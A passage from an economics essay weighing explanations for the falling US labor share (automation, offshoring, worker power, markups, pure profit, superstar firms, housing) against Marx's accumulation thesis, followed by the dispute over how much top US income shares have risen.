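In more recent data, the net share for nonfinancial corporations dropped after the pandemic, from 68.2% in 2021 to 66.4% in 2022, then held steady for three years and was 66.9% in 2025. These shares are the Bureau of Economic Analysis' figures for employee pay divided by its *Net value added of nonfinancial corporate business*. The data predate the September 2026 revision, which lowered output growth in this sector for 2024 and 2025 and so may raise the net share slightly.

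The gross share of the same companies has fallen further. Dividing the Bureau of Economic Analysis' figure for labor cost per unit of output by its price per unit gives 57.1% in early 2025 and 55.8% a year later. If depreciation took the same fraction of output as in 2025, the net share was about 66% in early 2026, lower than in any of the previous five years. This measure doesn't include an estimate of self-employed people's pay, so the BLS assumption about that pay cannot explain the drop.

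Faster depreciation isn't responsible either. Comparing the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross value added of corporate business* with its *Net value added of corporate business* shows that depreciation rose from 15.0% of corporate output in 2021 to 15.3% in 2025. That increase would lower the gross labor share by only about 0.2 points.

The net share rose slightly between 2022 and 2025, so it may still be within its historical range, although the apparent drop in early 2026 makes that less certain. The effect of software is less clear. Companies may be spending a larger part of their output on it than in the 2010s, and nobody can say how much of the latest fall would disappear under the old rules until someone extends Koh's series. Atkeson's series also needs updating. The estimates for self-employment, reclassified profits and pay in shares cover earlier periods too, and Karabarbounis's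 comparison of several measures stops in 2022.

Classification could explain the whole fall since 2017 only if the distortions had grown by 3.5 points in nine years. That is more than twice the effect Smith estimates for the reclassification of profits, which built up over several decades. Classification may well account for some of the latest fall, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

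## Technology, trade and bargaining power as explanations of the falling labor share

Economists have proposed several causes for the part of the fall in labor's share that isn't due to classification. Besides rising profits at large firms, the main candidates are cheaper capital goods, automation, offshoring, weaker unions and slower growth. Any of these could make claim 1 true for the period, but few of them would support claim 4, that accumulation itself is the cause.

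### Cheaper capital goods

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) gives the explanation closest to claim 4. Since 1975, the price of investment goods, such as computers and machinery, has fallen by about 25% relative to consumer goods. This has made capital cheaper to use, so firms use more of it. If capital starts with 35% of income, a 25% fall in its cost raises its share to 37.6% when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25, but lowers it to about 32% when the elasticity is 0.7.

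Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated the elasticity by comparing long-run trends in corporate labor shares across 59 countries. The share trended down in 42 of them, and it tended to fall more where investment goods had become cheaper faster. This pattern implies an elasticity of about 1.25, at which cheaper investment goods would explain roughly half of a 5-point fall in the global labor share. The estimate uses only differences between countries, so a fall common to all of them could not have produced it by itself.

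Grossman and Oberfield doubt the result. Most other estimates of the elasticity are below 1. Investment goods also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though more slowly, while labor's share stayed stable. Opening to trade could also make imported machinery cheaper and lower labor's share for reasons unrelated to the price of machinery. They cite Andrew Glover and Jacob Short, who found that the correlation disappears if one selects the data differently or allows for changes in real interest rates.

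### Automation and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo emphasize changes in what machines can do. Suppose production consists of ten tasks, and buyers spend a tenth of their income on each. Workers perform seven tasks and machines three, so labor's share is 70%. If firms double the number of existing machines, the three machine tasks become cheaper, but labor still receives 70%. If a new machine takes over one of the workers' tasks, labor's share drops to 60%. If a new task that only people can do then replaces one of the machine tasks, labor's share returns to 70%.

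In 2019 Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this idea to American industries. After accounting for changes in wages and capital costs, they attributed any remaining fall in an industry's labor share to automation and any remaining rise to new tasks. They estimated that automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks offset nearly all of this. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced demand by about 0.7% a year, and new tasks offset only half of that.

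Changes within sectors account for most of the recent decline in their data. Goos and van't Klooster (2026), in *Latent changes in the labour share*, show that the total for shifts between sectors is small because large movements cancel out. A more serious problem is that Acemoglu and Restrepo infer automation from what other causes don't explain. If an industry's unions weaken or its firms raise their markups, their method can count the result as automation.

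Their research on robots is more direct. They found that wages and employment fell in American local labor markets with more exposure to robots, relative to less exposed ones. Exposure to other capital, including information technology, was associated with relative increases in both, which supports the distinction between automation and more capital of the same kind. They had no local data on labor shares. In Germany, where such data exist, Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors found that labor's share fell in more exposed places relative to less exposed ones.

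### Offshoring

When a company moves its most labor-intensive work abroad, labor receives a smaller share of the income from the work that remains at home. Michael Elsby and co-authors tested this in 2013 by comparing American industries. They measured each industry's exposure to imports by how much more it would have to produce to meet all American demand at home. Between 1993 and 2010, labor's share fell more in industries whose exposure grew more. They calculated that imports could explain 3.3 percentage points of a 3.9-point fall in the share of income going to payrolls, or about 85%.

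Their measure doesn't distinguish imports from low-wage countries from other imports, and some other factor may both raise an industry's imports and lower its labor share. Later tests conflict. Christian vom Lehn isolated the part of import growth that came from China's export boom and still found an effect, but David Autor and co-authors found that labor's share did not fall more in manufacturing industries with greater exposure to Chinese imports. Karabarbounis and Neiman add that labor's share also fell in China, India and Mexico, which a simple account of jobs moving to poorer countries would not predict.

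### Weaker worker power

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020 that workers used to receive part of their employers' profits as higher wages, and lost much of it as unions declined and shareholders became more demanding. They estimated this extra pay by measuring how much more union members, employees of large firms and workers in certain industries earned than similar people elsewhere. It fell from about 12% of nonfinancial corporations' net output in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s, a drop nearly large enough to account for the whole fall in that sector's labor share. They also found that labor's share was higher in states and industries where workers received more of this pay.

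The decline of unions fits the timing poorly, because most of it came before most of the fall in labor's share. Union membership in the private sector fell from about a third of workers in the 1950s to about 9% in 2000 and 6% in 2019. The decline also has causes of its own. Technology can give skilled workers better options outside a union, and employers can threaten to move production abroad.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) provide evidence that explanations based on automation and worker power overlap. The jobs that automation eliminated had paid about 35% more than the displaced workers could expect elsewhere. Losing this premium accounts for a fifth of the relative wage decline among the groups most exposed to automation. A study of automation and a study of worker power could both count that loss.

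### Slower growth

Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (2017), in *The productivity slowdown and the declining labor share*, propose that slower productivity growth reduced labor's share of income. In their model, the slowdown lowers interest rates by more than it lowers wage growth, which makes a longer education worthwhile. Better-educated workers can use more capital, so capital becomes scarcer relative to workers' skills. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, this scarcity raises capital's share of income.

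In a model calibrated to the early postwar United States, a one-percentage-point slowdown in the growth of income per head can explain between half and all of the fall in labor's share. The mechanism could therefore be large enough, but the calibration doesn't test whether it operated. American productivity growth slowed in the 1970s but revived between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when labor's share began its steepest decline. Slow adjustment through schooling might explain the delay, but it would make the theory harder to check.

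### Why the explanations add up to too much

Most of these studies compare industries, regions or countries, and their results can't simply be scaled up to a national total. Suppose every workshop has one machine and two workers and produces output worth 100. Each worker earns 30, so labor receives 60. The machine's owner receives the other 40, which is just enough to make building machines worthwhile. A new tool then lets one worker do the job of two.

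At first only furniture makers have the tool. The wage depends on the whole labor market and stays at 30, so a furniture workshop pays 30 to labor and 70 to its owner. Labor's share falls from 60% to 30% in furniture and stays at 60% everywhere else. A researcher who compares industries correctly finds that the tool lowers an industry's labor share by 30 points relative to the others.

Now suppose every industry adopts the tool. Machines earning 70 are very profitable, so owners build more of them and compete for workers to run them, until the wage reaches 60 and owners again earn 40. Labor's share is back to 60%, not the 30% that the comparison implied. The comparison did not capture the rise in wages because it affected every industry at once.

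The same problem may affect one of the largest estimates of automation's effect. Autor and Anna Salomons compared industries in 19 countries between 1970 and 2007 and attributed a fall of about 7 points in labor's share to automation, which they measured by productivity growth. In their data, an industry's labor share falls by about 0.58% for each 1% of productivity growth. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that the share would fall by about 0.54% if technology worked like the tool in the example, making each worker more productive without changing the national share in the long run. The industry data are therefore consistent with either a large national effect or almost none.

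Grossman and Oberfield find that the published explanations together account for three or four times the actual fall. Studies attribute 85% of the American decline to offshoring, nearly all of it to weaker worker power and at least half to slower growth. Glover and Short attribute another 59% to an aging workforce, because older workers change jobs less readily and so have less bargaining power over pay. These estimates add up to almost three times the fall, even without cheaper capital, automation or market power. The sum is only rough because the studies use different periods and measures.

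Part of the excess comes from counting one cause several times. Cheaper computing can help firms automate, help the largest firms grow, and make offshoring easier, which can weaken unions. Separate studies may then attribute the same lost income to each of these effects. Researchers looking for the cause of a fall are also more likely to study and publish on forces that lower the share than on forces that raise it. Some explanations contradict each other. Cheaper capital can lower labor's share only if the elasticity is above 1, while the theory of slower growth works only if it is below 1.

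A total above 100% can still be correct, because if some forces raised labor's share, the forces that lowered it must add up to more than the net fall.

### Estimating the causes together

Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2020), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, use national data for the United States from 1983 to 2018 instead of comparing industries. They distinguish four causes by the pattern each should produce in the economy after four years. The table shows these patterns when each cause moves in the direction that raises output.

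| Cause | Wages | Hours worked | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Down | Down | Either |
| Weaker worker power | Down | Up | Either |
| Lower markups | Up | Either | Down |
| Cheaper investment goods | Up | Either | Up |

Automation is the main cause of movements in labor's share. Rising markups are the second, and have been important over the last 20 years, especially since the 2008 financial crisis. Cheaper investment goods, if anything, raised labor's share. This contradicts Karabarbounis and Neiman and implies that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, which makes them complements.

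The method does not assume whether cheaper investment goods raise or lower labor's share, so this last result is informative. But the method counts any force that raises output while lowering wages and hours as automation, and that could include offshoring.

*Understanding the Transatlantic Divide in Labor Income Shares* (Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 1960–2023 and to the four largest euro-area economies. The table gives the paper's estimates as percentage changes in the labor share, so a 5% fall from a share of 60% is a fall of 3 percentage points.

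| Cause | US, 1981–2000 | US, 2001–2022 | Europe, 1981–2000 | Europe, 2001–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-saving technology, including offshoring | −1.2 | −6.5 | −2.8 | +1.8 |
| Labor supply and bargaining power | −0.4 | +1.2 | −7.3 | −2.4 |
| Markups | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| Cheaper capital and general technical progress | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Total | +0.1 | −4.9 | −10.2 | +0.7 |

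They add data on automation patents and imports to separate automation from offshoring in the United States. They attribute 5.0 points of the 6.2% fall in the labor share between 2001 and 2014 to automation and 0.7 points, or about 11% of the fall, to globalization, far less than Elsby's 85%. The split depends on their assumption that automation raises patents relative to imports and globalization does the reverse.

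The American results barely change with other measures of labor's share. The European evidence that capital and labor are complements is weaker, because the contribution of capital and general technology turns negative under looser statistical assumptions or when France, Italy or Spain is left out.

Estimating all the causes in one model keeps their total from exceeding the actual fall, but estimates of each cause's contribution still differ between models. Bazot and Guerreiro (2025), in *A decomposition of the labor share decline in the US business sector*, find two main causes over the past three decades: the displacement of workers from tasks and a shift of rents from labor to capital. They find no long-run effect from ordinary substitution of capital for labor. Feijoo Moreira (2022) attributes almost two thirds of the American fall to market power and the rest to technology. There is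 good evidence that automation is a major cause in the United States, but estimates of its exact contribution depend heavily on the model.

These estimates don't settle what caused the latest fall. Neiman argued in a 2026 newspaper column that technology must be a leading candidate for the cause of the rapid decline over the previous five quarters, with AI as the newest example. His argument rests mostly on how much work AI could soon do, which is weak evidence about how it has already affected the labor share.

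### Is accumulation the cause?

Only the theory of cheaper capital goods resembles claim 4. In that theory, capital's share rises because firms acquire more capital, though the process starts with better ways of making machines rather than with saving. If capital and labor are complements, as most of the evidence suggests, accumulation by itself raises labor's share. In the theory of slower growth, capital's share rises because capital has become scarce relative to skills, which is nearly the opposite of claim 4. Offshoring and weaker unions can lower labor's share without any increase in the stock of capital.

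Automation is harder to classify. The evidence for it is mostly about machines that can do new tasks, not about adding more machines of the same kind. But Marx expected accumulation to bring labor-saving machinery, and firms do need capital to automate. An economist defending his version of claim 4 could argue that accumulation lowers labor's share by causing automation.

According to one theory, if accumulation makes labor scarce and expensive, inventors have more reason to look for ways to save labor. In the versions Grossman and Oberfield review, however, this response pulls labor's share back toward its earlier level and does not explain why it would keep falling. In 2022 they thought such stabilizing forces made a continued decline unlikely. The official American share has since fallen to a record low, so these forces are either slow or weaker than expected.

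## Profits and rents versus returns on capital

Capital's share of income, as usually measured, includes both returns on capital and pure profit. A baker with $100,000 worth of ovens needs some return on them, or she would do better to sell them and invest the money elsewhere. If she owns the only bakery in town, she can also charge more than she needs to cover that return and her other costs. Economists call the excess pure profit, and it is a rent because it comes from having no rivals rather than from owning more ovens. If capital's share has risen because of pure profit, the rise gives little support to claim 4, that accumulation itself is the cause.

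### Splitting income three ways

Leaving aside taxes on production,

income = pay for labor + (required return × value of capital) + pure profit.

The required return is roughly what it would cost to rent a dollar's worth of capital for a year. It covers what lenders and shareholders could earn elsewhere, plus depreciation, minus any expected rise in the capital's price. Most firms own their buildings and machines, so economists have to estimate this cost. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai 2020) gives the example of a firm with offices worth $880,000 and laptops worth $70,000. The required return is 5% on the offices and 41% on the laptops, so using both for a year costs $72,700. If the firm's output is $500,000 and it pays employees $360,000, the remaining $67,300 is pure profit. The 28% of output that doesn't go to employees is about half capital costs and half pure profit.

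When interest rates fall, those two halves can move in opposite directions. In the invented economy below, capital loses 7% of its value each year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 |
| Interest rate | 8% | 3% |
| Required return | 15% | 10% |
| Value of capital | 200 | 240 |
| Pay for labor | 70 | 65 |
| Capital costs | 30 | 24 |
| Pure profit | 0 | 11 |

If cheaper borrowing cuts the cost of each unit of capital by a third and firms respond by using a fifth more, capital costs fall from 30% of income to 24%. They would stay at 30% only if firms used 50% more capital. If labor's share also falls, from 70% to 65%, pure profit rises from zero to 11%. Someone who divided income only between labor and capital would see capital's share rise from 30% to 35%, and might conclude that machines had replaced workers.

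Cheap borrowing doesn't create lasting profit by itself. Under strong competition, rivals who could also borrow at 3% would cut prices until the pure profit disappeared. The same output would then sell for 89, and labor would receive 65 of that, or 73%. Lasting pure profit therefore suggests that something is preventing this competition.

### Pure profit since 1984

Barkai applied this method to American nonfinancial corporations. The table gives the start and end of his trend lines.

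| | 1984 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Required return | 18.9% | 13.3% |
| Capital costs as a share of output | 32% | 25% |
| Pure profit as a share of output | −5.6% | 7.9% |

Labor's share fell by 6 or 7 percentage points over the same period. For every dollar they spent on labor, firms had capital costs of 49 cents in 1984 and 42 cents in 2014. This decline is hard to reconcile with any theory in which firms replaced workers with capital, because that should have raised capital costs relative to labor costs. The increase in pure profit was worth $1.2 trillion in 2014, or $14,600 for each employee in the sector.

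The trend line starts below zero, which means that the average firm in 1984 was not covering the cost of its capital. That can happen for a while, but the required return may also have been overestimated when interest rates were high. Most of the rise in pure profit depends on this estimate. Barkai's figures imply that capital was worth about 1.7 years of output in 1984 and 1.9 years in 2014. If the required return had stayed at 18.9%, capital costs would have risen to 35.5% of output by 2014, and pure profit would have been −2.6%. So the fall in the estimated required return accounts for about 10.5 of the 13.5 points by which pure profit rose.

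The weakest part of the estimate is the return shareholders require, which nobody can observe. Barkai assumes it equals the yield on ten-year government bonds plus a constant 5 percentage points for risk. If that premium has grown, he overstates the rise in pure profit. He cites several studies that find the premium has been flat or falling since the 1980s, and if it has fallen, he understates the rise.

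Some of the apparent profit might also be a return on assets that official statistics leave out, such as brands and staff training. Barkai notes that a lower required return makes these assets cheaper to use too, so they can explain the rise in profit only if they grew much faster than output. He tried many scenarios for missing capital, and none explained the whole rise. Those that explained most of it required missing capital in 2014 to be worth much more than all the structures, equipment and intellectual property in the official data. Missing capital is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but it could explain some of it.

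### Factorless income

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *What to do with missing payments to factors of production*, call the residual "factorless income" because they doubt that it is profit. They extended the calculation back to the 1960s and found that the residual was high until it collapsed around 1980, then slowly rose to just below its earlier level. A series that begins in 1984 therefore starts near the low point. Estimated capital costs also move almost one for one with the real interest rate, so the residual moves in the opposite direction.

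If the residual is pure profit, market power must have been about as great in the 1960s as it is now and nearly vanished in between. Karabarbounis and Neiman add that technology would have had to improve and deteriorate at implausible rates to explain the amounts of labor and capital firms used. The first of two alternatives they consider is that firms make investments that statisticians miss. Missed investment of only a few percent of GDP a year would be enough to explain the residual, but the hidden capital stock would have to be implausibly large at the start of the period.

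The second explanation, which they find most promising, is that the return firms actually require has not fallen along with bond yields, perhaps because investors want more compensation for risk. They acknowledge that this needs direct evidence. This explanation would also have to account for why firms' required return was at a historic high in 1960, when bond yields were not.

These interpretations differ on what owners are paid for, but not on how much they receive. If the required return on capital fell as far as Barkai estimates, ordinary returns played no part in labor's loss. If it never fell, capital costs in his data rose by 3.5 percentage points of output, so ordinary returns would account for about half of labor's loss.

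### Have markups risen?

Another way to look for market power avoids the required return altogether. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, used the accounts of listed American companies to estimate markups, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. For each firm,

markup = output elasticity × sales / cost of goods sold.

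The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of inputs such as labor and materials. If it is 0.9, a firm without market power spends 90% of its revenue on those inputs. A firm with the same elasticity that spends 100 of its 140 in revenue on them has a markup of 0.9 × 140/100 = 1.26, so its price is 26% above marginal cost.

De Loecker and colleagues found that the average markup of price over marginal cost rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median markup did not change, but a minority of firms raised theirs sharply, and sales shifted toward firms with high markups. Some of the extra revenue paid for overheads, which grew from 15% to 21% of total costs. Profit after all costs also rose, from about 1% of sales to 8%.

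These figures were among the main evidence that American markets had become less competitive, but they have not held up well. In a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found that the original code had discarded 27% of the observations, which the published article did not mention. Most of these came from companies that did not report selling and administrative expenses separately, as accounting rules allow. Ford, Citigroup and UPS, for example, have not always reported them separately. Such companies tend to have lower markups, and the gap has widened, so leaving them out exaggerates the rise in markups.

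With those observations restored, markups rise gradually until 2008 and then jump. Nearly all of the jump is in finance and insurance, where sales in the data include interest received but costs usually exclude interest paid. The method gives the mortgage company Fannie Mae a markup of 267% in 2011 and 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup was a little under 1.30 in the mid-1980s and still only about 1.35 in 2016.

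De Loecker and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a few small drug companies, with costs but hardly any sales, distort the full sample. Benkard and colleagues answered convincingly by removing the entire drug industry and getting nearly the same result. They also found that the average firm's own markup had fallen since 1980. But two of the original findings still hold in weaker form. Sales did shift toward high-markup firms, and the highest markups did rise, by about half as much as first reported.

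De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, argue that markups and profit rates have increased since 1980, largely because market shares have shifted. Baker and Scott Morton also defend the evidence for rising market power, arguing that studies with different methods and weaknesses reach the same conclusion. This is a good argument for the years after 1980, but over a longer period the methods give different results. Karabarbounis and Neiman note that estimated markups were largely flat before 1980, while the residual that Barkai calls profit was high and then collapsed.

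### Large firms with low labor shares

The shift of sales between firms is the best-supported part of the story, and it can lower labor's share even if no firm changes how it divides its income. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, use a simple model in which

a firm's labor share = labor's share under perfect competition / markup.

If labor would receive 70% of income under perfect competition, an ordinary firm with a markup of 1.2 pays 58% of its income to labor, and a "superstar" firm with a markup of 1.75 pays 40%. If superstars grow from 20% to 50% of the economy, labor's overall share drops from 55% to 49%, even though each kind of firm still pays labor the same share of its income.

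Autor and colleagues looked for this pattern in American census data on firms in six broad sectors since 1982. Sales became more concentrated in most industries, and labor's share fell more where concentration rose more. Most of the decline came from business shifting toward firms with lower labor shares, rather than from a lower share at the average firm. Payrolls also fell relative to sales, which a change in how statisticians count software cannot cause. Barkai independently found the same relation across industries. His estimates imply that rising concentration could explain most of the national decline, but like the industry estimates for automation and offshoring, they may not hold for the whole economy.

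Autor and colleagues think new technology or tougher competition moved customers toward the most productive firms. A website that compares prices, for example, helps the cheapest seller grow. They doubt lax antitrust enforcement is the main cause, because productivity and innovation grew faster in industries that were becoming more concentrated, and trends were similar in Europe, where regulators were stricter.

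Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, find that labor's share of the manufacturing sector fell from 61% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while the share at the typical plant rose by more than 3 points. As in the superstar account, output moved to plants with low labor shares. But at most of these plants, the labor share fell as the plant grew, rather than having been low all along.

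The advantage was also brief. Close to 60% of plants in the lowest fifth for labor share had left that group five years later, and on average their labor shares rebounded almost as far as they had fallen. Kehrig and Vincent call these plants "shooting stars". The plants had higher sales per worker but did not pay unusually low wages. Their sales were higher partly because they charged more than their competitors, which suggests a popular product or brand rather than a cheaper way of making things. Kehrig and Vincent found the same patterns for firms, so changes within large companies cannot explain the turnover.

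Concentration figures also depend on how one defines a market. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one hardware store, all under different owners. A national chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the trade. The largest firm's share of national trade rises from 10% to 50%, but the largest firm's share of each town's trade falls from 100% to 50%, and customers can choose between two stores for the first time. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, warns that concentration may be falling in markets defined narrowly by place or product, even as national figures rise.

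The local market is usually the right one for studying prices and profits, but claim 3, that production gathers in fewer, larger firms, is about national concentration. Ten independent shopkeepers have lost half their trade to one company, much as Marx expected, whether or not hammers have become cheaper. According to Autor and colleagues, the share of American employees who work for firms with more than 5,000 people rose from 28% in 1987 to 34% in 2016. This supports claim 3, although a rise of 6 percentage points in three decades is still far from one capitalist owning everything.

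### The long-run rise came from housing

Corporate profit explains very little of the growth in capital's share over the whole postwar period. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, measured the net capital share of private income in the G7 from 1948 to 2010. Housing's contribution rose from about 3 percentage points to nearly 10. The contribution of everything else fell until the 1970s and then only partly recovered. The table shows the shares, as percentages of net private income, for the five countries with data from before 1990.

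| Country and first decade | Housing, first decade | Housing, 2000s | Everything else, first decade | Everything else, 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950s | 5.3 | 8.2 | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| France, 1950s | 3.6 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 18.0 |
| Britain, 1950s | 1.2 | 7.3 | 27.2 | 23.4 |
| Japan, 1960s | 4.2 | 7.0 | 31.2 | 20.1 |
| Canada, 1960s | 6.6 | 8.6 | 22.5 | 27.2 |

Canada is the exception because its capital income outside housing also rose. In the other four countries, capital outside housing received a smaller share in the 2000s than at the start of the period.

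Rognlie attributes much of the growth in housing income to scarcity. Building became more expensive and land became harder to find, but people did not cut back much on housing, so total rents rose. Much of this rent is imputed, meaning that it is an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Homeownership did not spread nearly enough to explain a threefold increase. Rent control may explain some of the increase, because statisticians who valued owner-occupied homes at controlled rents would have understated housing income in the early decades.

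The housing result is a serious problem for Marx's theory of industrial capital, which concerns capital that employs workers. A family home employs nobody, and its owner is often a worker. The result fits Ricardo and George better, because they expected scarcity to enrich landowners, but the fit is imperfect. In Rognlie's rough estimates for the United States, buildings account for more of the increase in housing income than land does. Income from land used for other purposes fell from about 10% of net private output to about 2.5%, so land's total share probably fell.

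Profit may have contributed to the fall of the official American labor share, but housing did not. Rognlie used a three-way split much like Barkai's for American corporations and found that pure profit caused most of both the postwar fall in capital's share and its later recovery. Equipment's contribution moved in roughly the opposite direction, rising in the 1970s and 1980s and declining afterward. It should have done the reverse if firms had raised capital's share by accumulating machines.

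### Monopoly or accumulation

The distinction between a normal return and pure profit would have mattered little to Marx, since both are part of what he called surplus value. It doesn't matter for claim 1, that capital's share of income rises, because both are income not paid for work. Claim 4, however, depends on it. On Barkai's figures, capital costs fell relative to both output and wages while labor's share was declining, so returns on accumulated capital cannot have caused the decline. This doesn't settle whether the thesis still deserves credit for the outcome.

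The shift toward large firms that Autor and colleagues describe is much closer to Marx's account of centralization, in which large producers undersell small ones. Later Marxists made monopoly central to the theory. Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy argued in *Monopoly Capital* (1966) that giant corporations avoid price wars, so the surplus they collect tends to grow. They would have expected high profits at large firms, but the profit share that Karabarbounis and Neiman calculate collapsed about 14 years after the book appeared. Falling markups within firms and rapid turnover among low-labor-share plants are also hard to reconcile with entrenched monopolies. Profits can also rise without new monopolies if workers lose bargaining power.

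Pure profit may also explain why the return on capital, r, stayed high as capital accumulated, which Piketty explained with a high elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. His r is the average return that owners actually receive, including pure profit. In Barkai's data this return, before corporate taxes and depreciation, rose from about 15.6% to 17.5% between 1984 and 2014, even though the required return fell and capital grew relative to output. If rising pure profit kept r high, capital need not be an easy replacement for labor.

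Profit can also increase wealth without any saving. In the invented economy, firms own capital worth 240 and earn pure profit of 11 a year. If investors expect that profit to last and discount it at 5% a year, it adds 220 to the value of the firms' shares. The gain goes to whoever holds the shares when investors first expect the profit, so fortunes can grow much faster this way than through reinvested income.

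## The dispute over top income shares in the United States

The richest 1% of Americans received 8.0% of the income on individual tax returns, excluding capital gains, in 1979 and 17.6% in 2019. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, treat that rise as uncontroversial. Their main critics are Gerald Auten, a former Treasury economist, and David Splinter, who works for Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, start from almost the same figures, but the two teams disagree about the income that does not appear on tax returns.

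### Income missing from tax returns

In 2019, 42% of national income was missing from individual tax returns, up from 34% in 1979. Employers' spending on health insurance is exempt from tax, as is investment income inside pension accounts. Returns also leave out homeowners' imputed rent. An ordinary corporation (a C-corporation) reports profit on its own return, so its shareholders report only the dividends it pays them. Some people also hide income from the tax authorities. National accountants estimate a total for each kind of missing income, but researchers must then work out who received it, usually by assuming that it is distributed like something they can observe.

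| Income share of the richest 1% | 1979 | 2019 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income on tax returns | 8.0% | 17.6% | 9.6 |
| Pretax, Piketty and colleagues | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| Pretax, Auten and Splinter | 9.4% | 13.8% | 4.4 |
| Posttax, Piketty and colleagues | 8.5% | 15.1% | 6.6 |
| Posttax, Auten and Splinter | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.4 |

The contrast is just as sharp over a longer period. Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe note in *Measuring Income Inequality* that between 1960 and 2019 the posttax share rose from 9% to 15% in one series and from 8% to 9% in the other.

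According to the 2026 paper, income reported on tax returns contributes 4.9 percentage points to both teams' estimates of the richest 1%'s pretax income share in 1979 and 9.9 points in 2019. The rest comes from income missing from the returns. Piketty and colleagues in effect assign the richest 1% about 17% of this missing income in 1979 and 21% in 2019, while Auten and Splinter assign them 13% and then 9%. Auten and Splinter can be right only if missing income became more equally distributed while reported income became much less so.

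That is possible because the mix of untaxed income has changed. Auten and Splinter calculate that between 1962 and 2019, untaxed labor income going to the bottom 90%, such as health insurance, grew from 4% to 12% of national income, while untaxed capital income going to the top 1% fell from 4% to 2%. But both teams distribute employer health insurance in much the same way, so its growth explains little of the gap between their estimates.

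### The case for a smaller rise

Much of Auten and Splinter's case concerns the 1986 tax reform, which cut the top tax rate on individuals from 50% to 28%, below the new corporate rate of 34%. Suppose a company earns $1,000,000 a year after paying its owner a salary of $200,000. If it is a C-corporation and keeps all its profit, the owner reports only the salary. If it becomes an S-corporation, the owner must report $1,200,000, six times as much, although the business earns no more than before. About a third of the increase in the reported top share between 1962 and 2019 came in the years just before and after the reform.

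Adding retained corporate profit to people's incomes largely corrects for this. It raises Auten and Splinter's estimate of the top share by 1.8 points in 1979 but by only 0.7 in 2019. Piketty and colleagues also add retained profit, so the argument applies more to the raw tax figures than to their series.

Falling marriage rates also distort the raw figures. If 1,000 married couples file 1,000 returns, the top 1% is ten couples. If the poorer 500 couples had never married, they would file 1,000 returns instead of 500, and the top 1% would grow to 15 returns, all from married couples. The top 1%'s share of income would rise although nobody's income had changed. Between 1960 and 2019, the proportion of returns from married couples fell from 67% to 37%, but only from 90% to 85% in the top 1%. Auten and Splinter therefore form groups with equal numbers of people. Piketty and colleagues split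 each couple's income between two adults, which has a similar effect.

Auten and Splinter also found that Piketty and colleagues, in their original 2018 estimates, had mistakenly used transfers between retirement accounts to infer who earned pension income. The largest transfers belong to the rich, and correcting the mistake in 2020 helped lower the estimated top share by about a percentage point for recent years, although Auten and Splinter consider the correction incomplete.

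Their posttax result depends heavily on government benefits, which grew from 5% of national income in 1960 to 16% in 2019, counting medical care at what it costs the government. They estimate that the average posttax income of the bottom half has risen by about two thirds since 1979, after inflation.

### Eight differences

Piketty and colleagues compare the two methods item by item in their 2026 comment on Auten and Splinter's article, and identify eight differences that explain about three quarters of the gap. The table shows the share of each item that each method assigns to the top 1% in 2019, and how much the difference adds to the gap in the rise since 1979.

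| Item | Size, % of national income | Top 1% gets, Auten and Splinter | Top 1% gets, Piketty and colleagues | Effect on the rise, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' excess depreciation | 2.2 | 11% | 65% | 1.1 |
| S-corporations' exempt income | 1.7 | 28% | 56% | 0.5 |
| Tax evasion | 4.6 | 11% | 28% | 0.2 |
| Investment income in pensions | 6.7 | 6% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Retained corporate profit | 3.1 | 28% | 33% | 0.4 |
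| Consumption taxes | 6.6 | 7% | 19% | 0.5 |
| Government consumption | 15.7 | 6% | 15% | 0.8 |
| Government deficit | −3.6 | 18% | 15% | 0.2 |

Government consumption and the deficit affect only posttax income. The other six items account for 2.9 of the 3.8 points by which the two pretax trends differ, and all eight account for 3.8 points of the posttax gap of 5.2 points.

### Who receives partnerships' untaxed income?

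The largest item arises because tax law lets businesses deduct the cost of their assets faster than the assets wear out. Suppose a partnership spends 400 on a pipeline that will last 40 years and brings in 100 a year after running costs. The pipeline loses about 10 of its value each year, so the partners' economic income is 90. In 2019 the partnership could deduct the whole 400 at once, so the partners would report a loss of 300. The difference of 390 between their economic income and their reported income is excess depreciation. National income includes it, so economists have to add it to somebody's income.

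Partnerships deducted $589 billion for depreciation and similar costs in 2019, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that their assets lost only $178 billion in value. The excess was $411 billion, or 2.2% of national income, compared with almost nothing in 1980. It grew because more businesses became partnerships and because Congress made the deductions more generous. Sole proprietors as a group deducted about $44 billion less than their assets lost in value.

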